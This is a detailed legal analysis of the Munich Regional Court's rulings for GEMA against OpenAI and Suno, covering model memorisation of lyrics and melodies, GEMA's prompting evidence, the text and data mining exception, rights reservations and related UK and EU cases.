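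The Munich judgment has not changed Suno's position in the United States. Suno again relied on fair use in its September filing and in its 20 October answer to a second suit by the labels. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) reports that Suno also admitted the YouTube downloads in that answer and accused the labels of misusing their copyrights. Ten days later, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it had decided the fair use question in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The first case covers only 560 recordings, so a pause would let Suno test its main defence before it had to fight the second case, which covers 60,202.

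OpenAI also responded on 11 November 2025, the day it lost. A spokesperson said the company disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CGTN (2025). The spokesperson added that the decision concerned "a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect the millions of people, businesses and developers in Germany who use OpenAI's technology every day. This is true of the court's orders, but the court's reasoning would apply equally to other lyrics that the models can reproduce.

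OpenAI also called for clarity at the European level, because the case raises new questions about how copyright applies to AI. According to JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, OpenAI, like GEMA, had asked the Munich judges to refer the case to the CJEU.

### New models and safeguards

Suno launched a new generation of models, v6, on 9 September 2026. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) named Warner Music Group, BMG and the music distributor Believe among the partners that helped develop it, and announced that Suno would retire all its previous models. *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, from Music Business Worldwide, reported that Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said they would be retired the same day. By Suno's account, versions 3.5 and 4, the models in the Munich case, are therefore no longer available.

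The judgment can hardly have been the main reason for Suno's switch to licensed models. Suno had already promised them in November 2025, when it settled with Warner, and it confirmed the retirement of the old models in August 2026.

Brody said Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, which included licensed music but nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno also used data from its users. The company says this data records which of two generated versions a user preferred and does not include the audio that users upload. Brody attributed much of the improvement in quality to research and tuning rather than the training data.

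In September, Universal and Sony alleged in a new lawsuit that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). Brody had acknowledged that v6 draws on technical lessons and user preferences from the earlier models, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Preferences about songs that an older model generated do carry some information over from that model. But a record of which version a user liked contains far less of a song than a recording does, so the labels' allegation would be much stronger if Suno had also trained v6 on the generated audio.

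Which compositions v6 was trained on matters more for GEMA. Shulman's announcement does not mention a collecting society, and a recording licensed from Warner may contain a work by a GEMA member. Training v6 from scratch would have removed the six songs only if the new training data contained no version of them.

Suno has also tightened its controls on users. In 2024 it was already blocking prompts that named an artist and scanning uploaded audio for commercial recordings. Shulman said in announcing v6 that Suno now also screens lyrics for unauthorised use. GEMA obtained its evidence by entering the original lyrics, so an effective filter could prevent users from repeating those tests. The filter would not remove a song from the model, though, and the Munich court treats storage in the model as an infringement in its own right.

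Since 3 September 2026, Suno has limited downloads to 20 a month on its cheaper subscription and 60 on the more expensive one, while free users get seven in total. A subscriber who can generate 500 songs a month can therefore download only 20 of them. One of GEMA's concerns is that generated songs reach streaming services. The cap should reduce the number that do, but it doesn't affect songs played on Suno itself. Suno's new terms also forbid users from stream-ripping its outputs, which means saving the audio as it streams.

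In the comments that Reuters and JUVE Patent quoted after the ruling, OpenAI announced neither a new lyrics filter nor licensed training data. It had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany, but it did not say whether GPT-4o, the other model in the case, would remain available.

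## Whether the models contain the songs, and who is responsible for the outputs

OpenAI and Suno both deny that their models contain songs. GEMA had no access to either model's parameters, and the parameters are numbers from which nobody can read a melody, so it used the models' outputs as evidence of what they contain. The Munich Regional Court accepted this method in both cases. It reasoned that the songs were in the training data, that simple prompts produced recognisable versions of them and that coincidence could not explain the match, so each model must have kept a copy. Computer scientists call it memorisation when a model retains a training work in its parameters well enough to reproduce it recognisably.

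If a model contains a song, the model itself is an infringing copy, even if no user ever asks for that song. This also makes it much harder for the developer to blame users for the outputs.

### The lyrics in ChatGPT

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on all nine lyrics. According to LG München I, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, then for the writer's name, and then for the chorus and first two verses. They used ChatGPT with GPT-4, and custom assistants built on GPT-4o in which they had switched off web search. ChatGPT did not search the web for any of these answers, so it could not have copied the words from a website when it answered.

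The custom assistants were not entirely neutral, however, because GEMA's lawyers had described them as experts who know all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely. OpenAI argued that this instruction and the repeated testing had provoked the answers. It also pointed out that almost all of the answers differed from the originals, and called them hallucinations, meaning false or invented output. The instruction may well have made ChatGPT more willing to answer, but it contained none of Herbert Grönemeyer's lyrics, so it cannot have been the source of the correct lines.

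A long correct passage is good evidence of memorisation because a language model produces text one token at a time. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the system then picks one, usually with some randomness. If a verse has 100 tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 0.99, the chance of getting the whole verse right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 0.999 it is about 90 per cent, and at 0.5 it is practically zero. A model that had learned only the general patterns of German pop lyrics would rarely give such high probabilities to the particular words of "Bochum". GEMA argued that the probabilities for memorised text are often close to 100 per cent, and that the mistakes came from the random choice that OpenAI adds afterwards. OpenAI denied that its technology has a separate step of this kind.

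PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges compared the model's answers with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics are long and complex. Passages translated by datenrecht.ch show that the judges were convinced the model contains the lyrics.

Some of the undisputed facts also helped GEMA. ChatGPT sometimes returns text that partly matches its training data, for example because the text appeared on many websites, and researchers have found no complete remedy. OpenAI told the court that nobody can yet make a trained model unlearn a particular text. OpenAI could still argue that the model had only learned a tendency to put certain words in a certain order, but a song lyric is itself a work made of certain words in a certain order.

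### The melodies in Suno's model

In the Suno case, LG München I (2026) applied the same reasoning to music, where a match is harder to establish. A new recording of a song differs from the old one in its voice, instruments and many small details. Suno's tokens also leave out finer detail, so its model could hardly return an exact copy of any recording.

The court still defined memorisation as a "complete" adoption of training data, but explained that "complete" does not refer to the amount. The parameters only need to hold some of a work's content, not just patterns and correlations. Conventus Law reads this as a relaxation of the standard in the OpenAI case. Some relaxation was probably unavoidable, because if only exact copies counted, no model like Suno's would ever count as containing a song, however closely its outputs followed the original. But the finding now depends on how similar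 the output and the original sound to the judges.

The chamber asked whether the creative elements of each song were recognisable in the output, not whether the two pieces gave the same overall impression. It refused Suno's request for an expert on this point because the legal test is how an average listener would hear the music, and the judges considered themselves average listeners. They listened to both pieces and also compared transcriptions, on which the two sides differed only in places.

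Some of the matches are very close. The verse of "Forever Young" descends through a sequence of thirds (G–E, F–D, E–C), and Suno's version differs from the melody by one note. Every note in the verse of "Big in Japan" has a counterpart in Suno's version. Suno's "Atemlos durch die Nacht" has the tempo and key of the original and an almost identical chorus melody. It even ends the chorus phrase on G sharp minor, where a song in the German pop genre Schlager would normally resolve to a major chord. Suno's version of "Mambo No. 5" repeats the refrain's short melodic phrase over the same alternating bass, although it sometimes has a C flat instead of a C.

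The other two matches are looser. In "Daddy Cool", Suno kept the question-and-answer exchange between verse and chorus, but simplified the bass riff and changed the string parts. The verse of "Rasputin" resembles an old folk song, so the court saw the originality mainly in the combination of this verse with a new major-key chorus. Suno's chorus moves to a different major key, and its melody only partly matches the original. The judges heard this melody as a second, lower voice to the original tune.

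Suno also argued that its parameters take up too little space to hold even 1 per cent of the training data, and asked why they would hold these six songs in particular. LG München I considered this irrelevant, because GEMA had never claimed that the model holds everything. The size of the training set supports the court's view. Suno has told an American court that it trained on tens of millions of recordings. One per cent of that is at least 100,000, and a model far too small to hold that many songs could still hold thousands.

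Suno gave a reason why well-known songs might be among them. It said that training data can contain several versions of a work, and that the model then learns stronger links between metadata, such as the title or lyrics, and musical features, such as key and rhythm. A user who enters the same metadata therefore gets music with mostly similar features, according to Suno. Suno presented this as an alternative to memorisation, but the process it described is close to memorisation.

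The court also refused to appoint a technical expert on whether the model had stored the songs. It held that the definition of a copy is a legal question, that Suno had not engaged sufficiently with the studies GEMA submitted, and that Suno had offered no other plausible explanation for the outputs. The refusal is a weak point in the judgment because, although the definition is a legal question, whether a model has stored a particular melody is a factual one, and the two sides gave opposite technical accounts of it. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) predicts that expert evidence will be critical to how developers present such cases.

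### GEMA's prompts as an experiment

GEMA's staff and lawyers used one prompt for each song, which gave the lyrics, title and style but nothing about the melody, and entered it unchanged between 4 and 176 times. Suno generates two recordings each time, so the 338 entries should have produced 676 recordings. For each song, GEMA submitted the one recording that it said documented the infringement most strikingly.

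This was a search for the best example, and repetition makes a rare result easier to find. Suppose that a share p of all recordings are recognisable copies and that each recording is an independent attempt. The chance that a single recording is not a copy is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n recordings is a copy is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each prompt yields two recordings, so 4 prompts gave GEMA 8 recordings and 176 prompts gave it 352. If one recording in 100 is a recognisable copy, the chance of finding at least one is about 8 per cent with 8 recordings and about 97 per cent with 352.

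| Song | Identical prompts | Chance of a copy with one recording per prompt | Chance with two recordings per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | 4% | 8% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 8% | 15% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 13% | 25% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 71% | 92% |
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 83% | 97% |

*Both chances assume that one recording in 100 is a recognisable copy.*

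If 1 in 100 recordings of each song were a copy, GEMA would probably have found one for "Atemlos" and "Big in Japan", because it ran so many prompts for them. For each of the other four songs, it would probably have found nothing. The chance of finding a copy of all six would be only about 1 in 1,900, so the true rate was probably much higher for at least some of them. One copy among the 8 recordings of "Mambo No. 5" would be a rate of 12.5 per cent, while one among the 352 recordings of "Atemlos" would be about 0.3 per cent.

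These rates are correct only if GEMA found just one copy per song. GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing outputs, but it did not submit those outputs when Suno disputed this. GEMA may also have kept prompting after it found a good example, so it did not necessarily need 176 prompts for "Atemlos". If GEMA had submitted all 676 recordings, the court could have counted the copies.

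GEMA also chose the songs. Of the 3,779 prompts it entered, 338 (9 per cent) were for these six songs. LG München I set the other prompts aside as irrelevant, which is right if the question is whether the model contains these six songs. But if GEMA tried many songs and sued over those the model reproduced most closely, its results are weak evidence of how much else of its repertoire the model contains, or how often an ordinary user would get a copy.

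Repetition matters much less to the question of what the model contains. Entering a prompt again does not change the parameters, and a copy that appears in one of 352 recordings still needs an explanation. If the lyrics and style narrowed each note of a 40-note melody to two equally likely options, which is a generous assumption for Suno, a recording would match at least 36 notes by luck about once in 11 million attempts. The chance of such a match in 352 attempts would be about 1 in 31,000. This is only an illustration, because real melodies follow conventions and their notes are not independent, but it shows why one long match can be enough to rule out coincidence. Suno did not claim that the matches were coincidental.

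For the same reason, the court did not think it mattered that identical prompts gave different results. The neural networks always perform the same calculation on the same input. In the transformer part of the system, randomness can enter only afterwards, when the system chooses among the likely tokens. The model can therefore contain a fixed version of a song but output it only some of the time.

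GEMA's experiment lacks a control. GEMA could have entered the lyrics of songs that Suno had certainly not trained on, such as unreleased ones, and checked how often Suno's output resembled the real melody. That would have tested Suno's main explanation, that the lyrics themselves caused the similarity.

### What the lyrics explain

Suno argued that GEMA had greatly influenced the output by giving the model the lyrics, because the number of syllables, their stress and the natural melody of the sentences determine a song's rhythm and the contour of its tune. The judges accepted only a small part of this. A stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, and a line with many syllables needs many notes. But the words do not determine the pitches, the intervals between them, the chords or the tempo. A composer can set the same text as a slow ballad or a fast dance song.

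The style in the prompt explains some further similarities. GEMA asked for "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for both "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and the court then counted the cool synthesiser sound among the similarities between the outputs and the originals. This is weak evidence, because many 1980s synth-pop songs sound like that. For "Rasputin", the judges considered that the identical rhythm made up for differences in the chorus melody, although rhythm is the feature that lyrics constrain most.

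Suno's "Atemlos" is in the same key as the original, and its chorus ends on the same unexpected chord. Neither the words nor the style can explain these matches. The close match in the verse of "Forever Young" is equally hard to explain without the original. GEMA's case is therefore much stronger for these two songs than for "Rasputin", even though the court reached the same result for all six songs.

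LG München I also relied on an experiment with nonsense lyrics. In *Bob's Confetti* (2025), Roh, Novack, Peng and colleagues replaced the words of songs with meaningless text that imitates the sound, rhyme and cadence of the originals. Suno's model was particularly good at producing music very close to the original songs. This supports Suno to the extent that the form of a text clearly influences the music. But the text seems to work more like a search term than a score. It leads the model to one existing melody out of countless possible ones, and that melody can only have come from the model's training.

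### Why parameters can count as a copy

Even if a model has stored a song, the stored version must still count as a copy in law. The reproduction right in Article 2 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive covers copies "by any means and in any form". German courts ask whether a physical object fixes the work in a way that lets people perceive it, directly or indirectly. People can read a printed lyric directly, but the music on a vinyl record is stored as a groove, so they perceive it indirectly, through a record player.

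LG München I put Suno's model in the same category as a record. Its parameters are stored on servers, and a user with an ordinary device can make the songs audible with a simple prompt. Suno objected that nobody has a "parameter player". The court replied that the music generator serves as the player, and that only the song has to be perceptible, not the individual parameters. It had applied the same test to the lyrics in ChatGPT.

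Two comparisons with ordinary files support this view. An MP3 leaves out sounds that people can hardly hear, but the CJEU still treats it as a copy of the music, so a model that discards detail can still be a copy too. A progressive JPEG scatters the information about a picture across the file, so it likewise does not matter that nobody can point to where in the model "Daddy Cool" is.

Both comparisons have limits. An MP3 player returns the same recording every time at the press of a button, whereas Suno's model must be given the lyrics, or something that sounds like them, and its results vary. All the data in a JPEG file belong to one picture, but Suno's model uses the same parameters to generate millions of different songs. The comparisons show that lost detail and scattered storage do not rule out a copy, but the court needed GEMA's outputs to determine whether a particular model holds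 one.

Suno argued that a copy must be stable and addressable, that anyone must be able to retrieve it repeatedly and regardless of context, and that a higher probability of a certain output was not enough. It relied on a legal opinion it had commissioned and on CJEU rulings, including one that refused to protect the taste of a spreadable cheese because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively. The Munich judges answered that the need for precise and objective identification concerns whether something is a work at all, and that the CJEU had itself named music as something people can identify in this way.

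The court also held that Suno's model meets Suno's own standard, because someone with full access to the parameters could retrieve the songs repeatedly and regardless of context. But it did not point to anyone who had done so and had refused to ask an expert. Legal scholars disagree on whether it is enough that a specialist with full access could make a work perceptible. Pesch and Böhme think it is, and the court agreed with them. Raue takes the opposing view in a commentary on the Copyright Act. GEMA does not need this broader argument, because its staff obtained the songs through the normal user interface.

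The ban on copying in the model applies to Germany, where Suno kept the model on servers close to its users. After the hearing, Suno said that it no longer kept any parameters there, but the judges disregarded the statement because it came too late. They added that removing the parameters would not have been enough anyway, since Suno had not signed a binding undertaking with a penalty. Rightsholders could still find it harder to bring such a claim over a future model if its servers are abroad.

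The court also held that the text and data mining exception does not cover copies in a model, because they are not used for further analysis.

### What researchers mean by memorisation

Most of the research that the court cited concerns language models. The judges found that specialists have generally known about the problem since 2021, when Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues published *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. According to LG München I, some researchers have since counted only identical text as a match, while others accept partial matches. For image models, researchers also count near matches whose pixels differ very slightly. Roh and colleagues combined automatic scores for features such as melody, rhythm and harmony with human listeners' judgments.

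Much of the dispute depends on how memorisation is defined. OpenAI said that researchers use "memorisation" only for a model's ability to return content identical to its training data. Suno distinguished exact copies from "memorisation effects", meaning outputs that only resemble certain training data, and argued that such effects do not prove that the model has memorised anything. GEMA replied that the term does not exist in research. If memorisation covers only exact copies, GEMA did not prove its case, because none of the six recordings is one. But copyright also protects a song against altered versions, so that definition would leave out much of what the law forbids.

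Researchers can test for memorisation more directly than by comparing outputs with originals. They can measure the probability a model assigns to each token, which is unusually high for memorised content. OpenAI's programming interface can return these probabilities. Users have no such access to Suno's model, so Suno holds the best evidence of what the model contains. GEMA argued that Suno should therefore have to explain the outputs, and the court did hold it against Suno that it had offered no plausible alternative explanation.

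Researchers suspect that models memorise works mainly because those works occur several times in the training data. A hit that people have uploaded and covered many times would therefore be much more likely to be memorised than an obscure album track. In the OpenAI case, GEMA said that at least 1 per cent of the training data was memorised. If the true figure is close to that, then under the reasoning in these judgments GEMA has a strong claim for its best-known songs but a weak one for most of the works it represents.

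### The English decision on Stability AI

One week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court reached a different result on an image generator in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). The picture agency Getty Images claimed that the AI developer Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom in the form of its model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim. Heather Newton of the law firm HSF Kramer, writing on Mondaq, understood the court to have found that the models do not retain copies of training materials in the traditional sense.

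The English and German decisions conflict less than they may seem to. As Simmons & Simmons point out, the High Court found no memorisation in the Stability model it considered, whereas the Munich court found it in Suno's and OpenAI's models. A model may contain some works and not others, so both findings can be correct. The technology does not clearly distinguish the cases, because Stability's models are diffusion models and Suno's system includes one too. The English judge also applied a different rule, from a British statute, on dealing in infringing copies.

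Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if nobody has made an actual copy. The judge who granted permission saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 10 November 2026. If Getty's argument succeeds, English law could go further than the Munich rulings, in which GEMA had to show that the models hold the songs.

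### Who makes the copy when a user enters a prompt

Every output creates another copy, at least briefly, on a server and in the memory of the user's device. Under German law, the maker of a copy is the person who technically brings it about, and the test is who has control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). Suno and OpenAI say the user has this control, because nothing is generated until someone enters a prompt. Suno's terms of use also forbid entering protected lyrics.

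LG München I held that Suno controls the process, because it selected the training data, trained the model and designed its architecture, while the user only triggers it. Suno compared itself to an online service for recording internet radio, where the Federal Court of Justice had treated the user as the maker of the recording. The Munich judges rejected this comparison. A person who records a radio programme chooses music that comes from someone else, and the service only provides the equipment. GEMA's staff supplied no music, so the melodies came from Suno.

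The court's reasoning is convincing for the music, even though someone who pastes in the complete lyrics of "Atemlos" and asks for Schlager probably wants to hear "Atemlos" and is, in the everyday sense, at least partly responsible for the result. The user does not supply the melody, and a model that had not kept the song could not reproduce it. The reasoning would be less convincing for the lyrics, had they been in dispute, because the user did supply them.

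In both cases, the court accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output. It distinguished simple, open-ended prompts from those that steer the result through suggestive instructions or repeated changes. Entering the same prompt 176 times does not steer the result, because the probabilities stay the same. This distinction will be hard to apply to some features, such as Suno's option to upload a sample recording. If someone uploads "Daddy Cool" and asks for a new version, the music comes from the user, and Suno's comparison with a recording service becomes much stronger.

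According to Conventus Law, the finding that Suno infringes directly requires both that the model has memorised the works and that they appear in response to open-ended prompts. If either condition is missing, a court would have to assess the developer as an intermediary and examine its role and intent separately. Developers therefore have good reason to reduce memorisation and block prompts that bring out protected songs, but they can hardly know in advance whether they have succeeded for every song.

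### Offering the songs to the public

The court found two separate communications to the public: Suno's offer of the model and the outputs themselves. The offer counts as one because users can call up the memorised songs through Suno's website, even if no one does. The court saw Suno as giving this access directly, not merely providing infrastructure for others.

GEMA mainly argued that Suno makes the songs available at a time of the user's choosing. The court rejected this because GEMA had not shown that users can get the songs with every prompt. It held that if a song takes up to 176 identical prompts to appear, the user does not choose the time. The same argument succeeded in the OpenAI case, where GEMA's lawyers had obtained the lyrics simply by asking for them.

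This is in tension with the rest of the judgment. The same songs are not available at a time of the user's choosing, but Suno holds them ready for retrieval. The court could reconcile the two because the general right of communication to the public does not require access at a chosen time. However, GEMA's limited evidence on frequency matters here, though not for the question of what the model contains.

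The court also had to find a public, meaning an indefinite and fairly large number of people. It found one because anyone can register with Suno and 2.21 million people visited the service in October 2024. In its view, that is enough even if only every fourth or every 176th prompt produces a copy. The calculation leaves out that most visitors never enter the lyrics of these songs. If one visitor in 10,000 tried "Atemlos" once, there would be 221 prompts for it in a month, and at a rate of 1 in 176 they would produce about one copy. The finding can still stand, because the test is how many people could have access, not how many use it. Suno's users also count as a new public, since the songwriters did not have them in mind when they allowed their songs on other websites.

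Suno argued that a court must always ask whether a provider plays a central role and acts deliberately. LG München I thought this necessary only for indirect infringers, but found that Suno met both conditions anyway. Suno decides how the model works and what goes into it, and it should have known about memorisation from the research. The judges also pointed to YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, and to a Reddit post from February 2025 whose author was surprised that Suno had started to reject original lyrics. Suno had told the court that people do not normally enter such lyrics, but the post suggests that at least some did, and that Suno added its filter only after GEMA had sued in January.

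Suno's last defence on the outputs was Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects services that store information provided by their users, as long as the service is neutral and does not know about or control the content. It is meant for companies such as web hosts, which cannot check everything their customers upload. The court refused Suno this protection because Suno's users provide only the prompt and its model generates the recording, so the songs were Suno's own content. Suno also lets users publish and share their songs, but GEMA's suit did not concern that service, so the court did not decide whether Article 6 protects it.

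## Whether the text and data mining exception permits the training

A developer must copy songs or lyrics to train a model on them. In the EU it needs permission for these copies unless an exception applies, and OpenAI and Suno both relied on the exception for text and data mining (TDM). The CJEU has not yet decided whether this exception covers generative AI. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, concluded on 3 November 2026 that it generally does. The Munich Regional Court refused to apply the exception to the songs and lyrics it found in the two companies' models, but its reasoning restricts developers less than GEMA's statements suggest.

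### The four conditions

The EU introduced the exception in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. The directive, as quoted by Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, for example patterns, trends and correlations. Companies may use the exception for commercial purposes and owe the authors nothing. It has four conditions:

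1. The act is a reproduction.
2. The copy serves text and data mining, and the developer keeps it only as long as that purpose requires.
3. The work is lawfully accessible.
4. The rightsholder has not reserved the right. For works on the internet, German law recognises a reservation only in machine-readable form.

Courts must also apply the "three-step test", a general limit on copyright exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests.

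The exception permits only copying, so it cannot justify communicating a song to the public. Even if OpenAI and Suno met all its conditions, it would not allow ChatGPT to display the lyrics of "Männer" to users, or Suno to offer its users a model that contains "Daddy Cool". The exception could cover only the copies made before and during training, and possibly those in the finished model.

The Munich court had to rule on only some of these copies under European law. GEMA's suit against OpenAI concerned the copies in the models and the outputs, not the compilation of the training data. According to Conventus Law, Suno trained its model in the United States, and the court applied US law to the training. In both cases, the court still had to decide whether the exception covers a copy that stays in a model.

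### Copies for analysis and copies that remain

In the OpenAI judgment, the court distinguished copies by their purpose. To prepare an analysis, a developer downloads a page with the lyrics of "Bochum", converts the text into another format and loads it into a computer's working memory. The exception covers these copies because they only prepare the analysis and do not affect the author's interest in exploiting the song. Training then extracts information from the text, such as which words tend to follow one another. If the lyrics also remain in the model, the exception does not cover that copy, because it is not needed to prepare the analysis and users can get the song from it. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* describes this as a distinction between temporary analysis and lasting reproduction.

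The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy to memorised works, even though legislators may not have known in 2019 that models memorise. The exception gives authors no payment, so extending it would leave them unpaid for a use of the work itself. The court added that the risk of memorisation arises entirely on the developer's side.

Developers can object that the court separated learning patterns from memorising texts, although both happen in the same calculation. Each training step adjusts the same parameters, whether the model is learning a rule of German grammar or a verse by Grönemeyer. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues that copying lawfully accessible works to develop an algorithm that estimates probabilities fits the directive's definition of text and data mining. It treats memorisation as an unintended error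 and would excuse it under the separate exception for incidental inclusion, which lets a film-maker leave a poster visible in the background of a scene.

The comparison with the poster is weak, because a lyric that ChatGPT returns on request is what the user asked for. The Munich court rejected this defence too. The point about the single calculation is harder to answer, but the exception depends on what a copy is for, and a developer can analyse the words of "Bochum" without keeping them in the finished model.

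The OpenAI judgment therefore does not make all unlicensed training illegal. The court accepted that language models fall within the exception in principle, but objected to what these particular models had retained. The think tank Open Future reads the judgment as accepting that the exception covers training when the model does not memorise the works. On this reading, OpenAI may train on a lyric without a licence if the model keeps only statistical information about it and OpenAI meets the exception's other conditions.

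On Open Future's reading, GEMA could demand a licence fee for works that leave no copy in the model, which may be most of its repertoire, only if its rights reservation was effective or OpenAI had obtained the works unlawfully. However, that reading relies on remarks the court did not need for its result, since GEMA had not asked it to forbid compiling the training data. A higher court could easily take a different view of that stage.

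The distinction also means that a developer could lawfully copy a million lyrics for training and still produce a model that infringes the rights in some of them.

### Lawful access to lyrics and to songs on YouTube

Many websites show lyrics openly, and the directive's preamble counts content that is freely available online as lawfully accessible. Some of these websites have no licence to show the lyrics. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar would exclude obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unlicensed collections of books and articles). An ordinary lyrics website would probably not count as obviously illegal, even if its operator had neglected to get a licence. OpenAI would therefore have a good chance of meeting this condition for lyrics it collected from open websites.

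Suno's position is much worse because it bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to download "Big in Japan", which anyone may listen to on the site. Szpunar thinks a developer relying on the exception may not circumvent technical protection measures. If that is right, Suno would fail the exception's lawful access requirement for the songs it ripped from YouTube, even if its model had memorised none of them.

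Suno could reply that the directive refers to lawfully accessible works, not lawfully acquired files, and that anyone can lawfully play the song. This reading would leave the condition with almost no effect, because a developer could take nearly any published song from a pirate site and still meet the condition if people could hear the song legally elsewhere.

In the United States, Suno relies on the distinction between access controls and copy controls. That distinction would help it less in Europe, because the EU's InfoSoc Directive also protects technical measures against copying. Suno might still question whether the cipher is an "effective" measure, as the directive requires, since free programs such as YT-DLP get past it. But a measure does not have to be unbreakable to be effective, because an unbreakable measure would need no legal protection.

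US law governed Suno's training in the Munich case, so the claim about training did not depend on lawful access under the European exception. Lawful access could matter on appeal for the copies in the model in Germany. If a higher court held that the exception can cover such copies after all, Suno would still have to explain how it obtained the songs. A newer model trained on files that a record label supplied would not have this problem, and the dispute would then be about GEMA's rights reservation.

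### Whether GEMA's reservation works

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than a year after GEMA's members authorised a reservation, so OpenAI probably gathered much of the training data before GEMA had reserved anything. A reservation cannot make earlier copying unlawful, but it may apply to later copies of the same lyrics, including those made to train GPT-4o. Suno released the two models in the Munich case in 2024, so a reservation is more likely to have existed when it copied the songs.

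The form of the reservation is a greater difficulty. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court considered it on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24), in a dispute between the photographer Robert Kneschke and LAION, a German non-profit. LAION had compiled a dataset of almost six billion links to images, with descriptions, which developers use to train image generators. To check whether the descriptions matched the images, LAION downloaded the images and compared them with the descriptions using software. It took one of Kneschke's photographs from the website of a picture agency whose terms of use prohibited access by automated programs.

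The Hamburg court ruled for LAION, holding that the download was text and data mining and that the agency's reservation was not machine-readable. Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph, could reliably interpret and act on a prohibition written in ordinary language.

The Hamburg decision is compatible with the Munich judgments, even though the rightsholder lost. LAION copied the picture to analyse it, and the dataset it published contained links instead of images. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* points out that the court expressly limited its reasoning to preparatory steps and left open whether the exception covers the subsequent training of generative models. A developer can cite the decision to defend compiling training data, but not to defend keeping songs in a model.

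The Hamburg ruling on machine-readability is the more worrying part for GEMA. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* compares decisions from Hamburg and Amsterdam and identifies two ways to understand a reservation of rights, as a declaration to people or as a signal to machines. It finds support for both in the directive. If only a signal to machines counts, the notice on GEMA's website and its letter to OpenAI's parent company may not be enough.

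Szpunar takes a more flexible view than the Hamburg court, which was considering the technology of 2021. By Cornelißen's account, he accepts robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should not access on a website, and Google-Extended, Google's control for this purpose. He would even accept a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can interpret it reliably. Language models have become much better at reading legal prose since 2021, so wording that may have been ineffective against LAION could be effective against a developer today. Cornelißen also reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training.

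These methods suit newspapers, which control their own websites, better than songwriters, whose songs appear on other people's sites. The services GEMA licenses must declare the reservation for it, but an unlicensed lyrics website has no contract with GEMA, and nothing directs a crawler that visits it to GEMA's own site. This is a good argument for the central declaration GEMA wants from lawmakers, with a register that crawlers could check for each work, and a reason to doubt that the current reservation protects GEMA's repertoire everywhere.

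Rightsholders would also have to find out whether developers respect their reservations. Szpunar refers them to the summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires developers of large models to publish. GEMA may learn from a summary that a developer used YouTube, but the summary does not have to list individual songs.

### Temporary copies and the AI Act

EU law also has an exception that permits certain temporary copies without a licence. It was written for technical copies, such as those a browser caches only so that a user can view a web page. The copy must be transient or incidental, be an essential part of a technical process, and have no economic significance of its own. Its only purpose must be to transmit a work through a network or to enable a lawful use.

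The Munich court rejected this defence because the copies in a model are permanent. They last as long as the model does, and the developer earns money by letting people use it. The defence would be more plausible for a fragment of a song held in a computer's memory for a fraction of a second during training. It would hardly cover a collection of complete recordings that a developer stores to use repeatedly in training.

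Suno relied on Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish this summary and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights reservations. The court did not accept that publishing the summary is enough. The argument appears weak because a duty to disclose what one has used is not permission to use it. The Act's preamble also expressly leaves copyright enforcement unaffected. According to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, Article 53 requires providers to comply with EU copyright rules wherever they train their models. If so, it would be a poor basis for Suno's defence, because Suno trained in the United States without a licence.

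Article 53 of the AI Act still gives developers some support. It requires them to respect reservations under the TDM exception, and a reservation matters only where the exception would otherwise apply. When EU legislators passed the Act in 2024, they therefore seem to have assumed that the exception covers at least some training of general-purpose models. But this is limited evidence of how the exception applies to works that a model retains.

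### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google*

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of free, ad-funded news websites, sued Google over the use of its articles in training and in the answers of Google's chatbot, Gemini. It relied on a right that protects press publishers against the online use of their publications, which is separate from copyright in the articles. In July 2023, one of its websites had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

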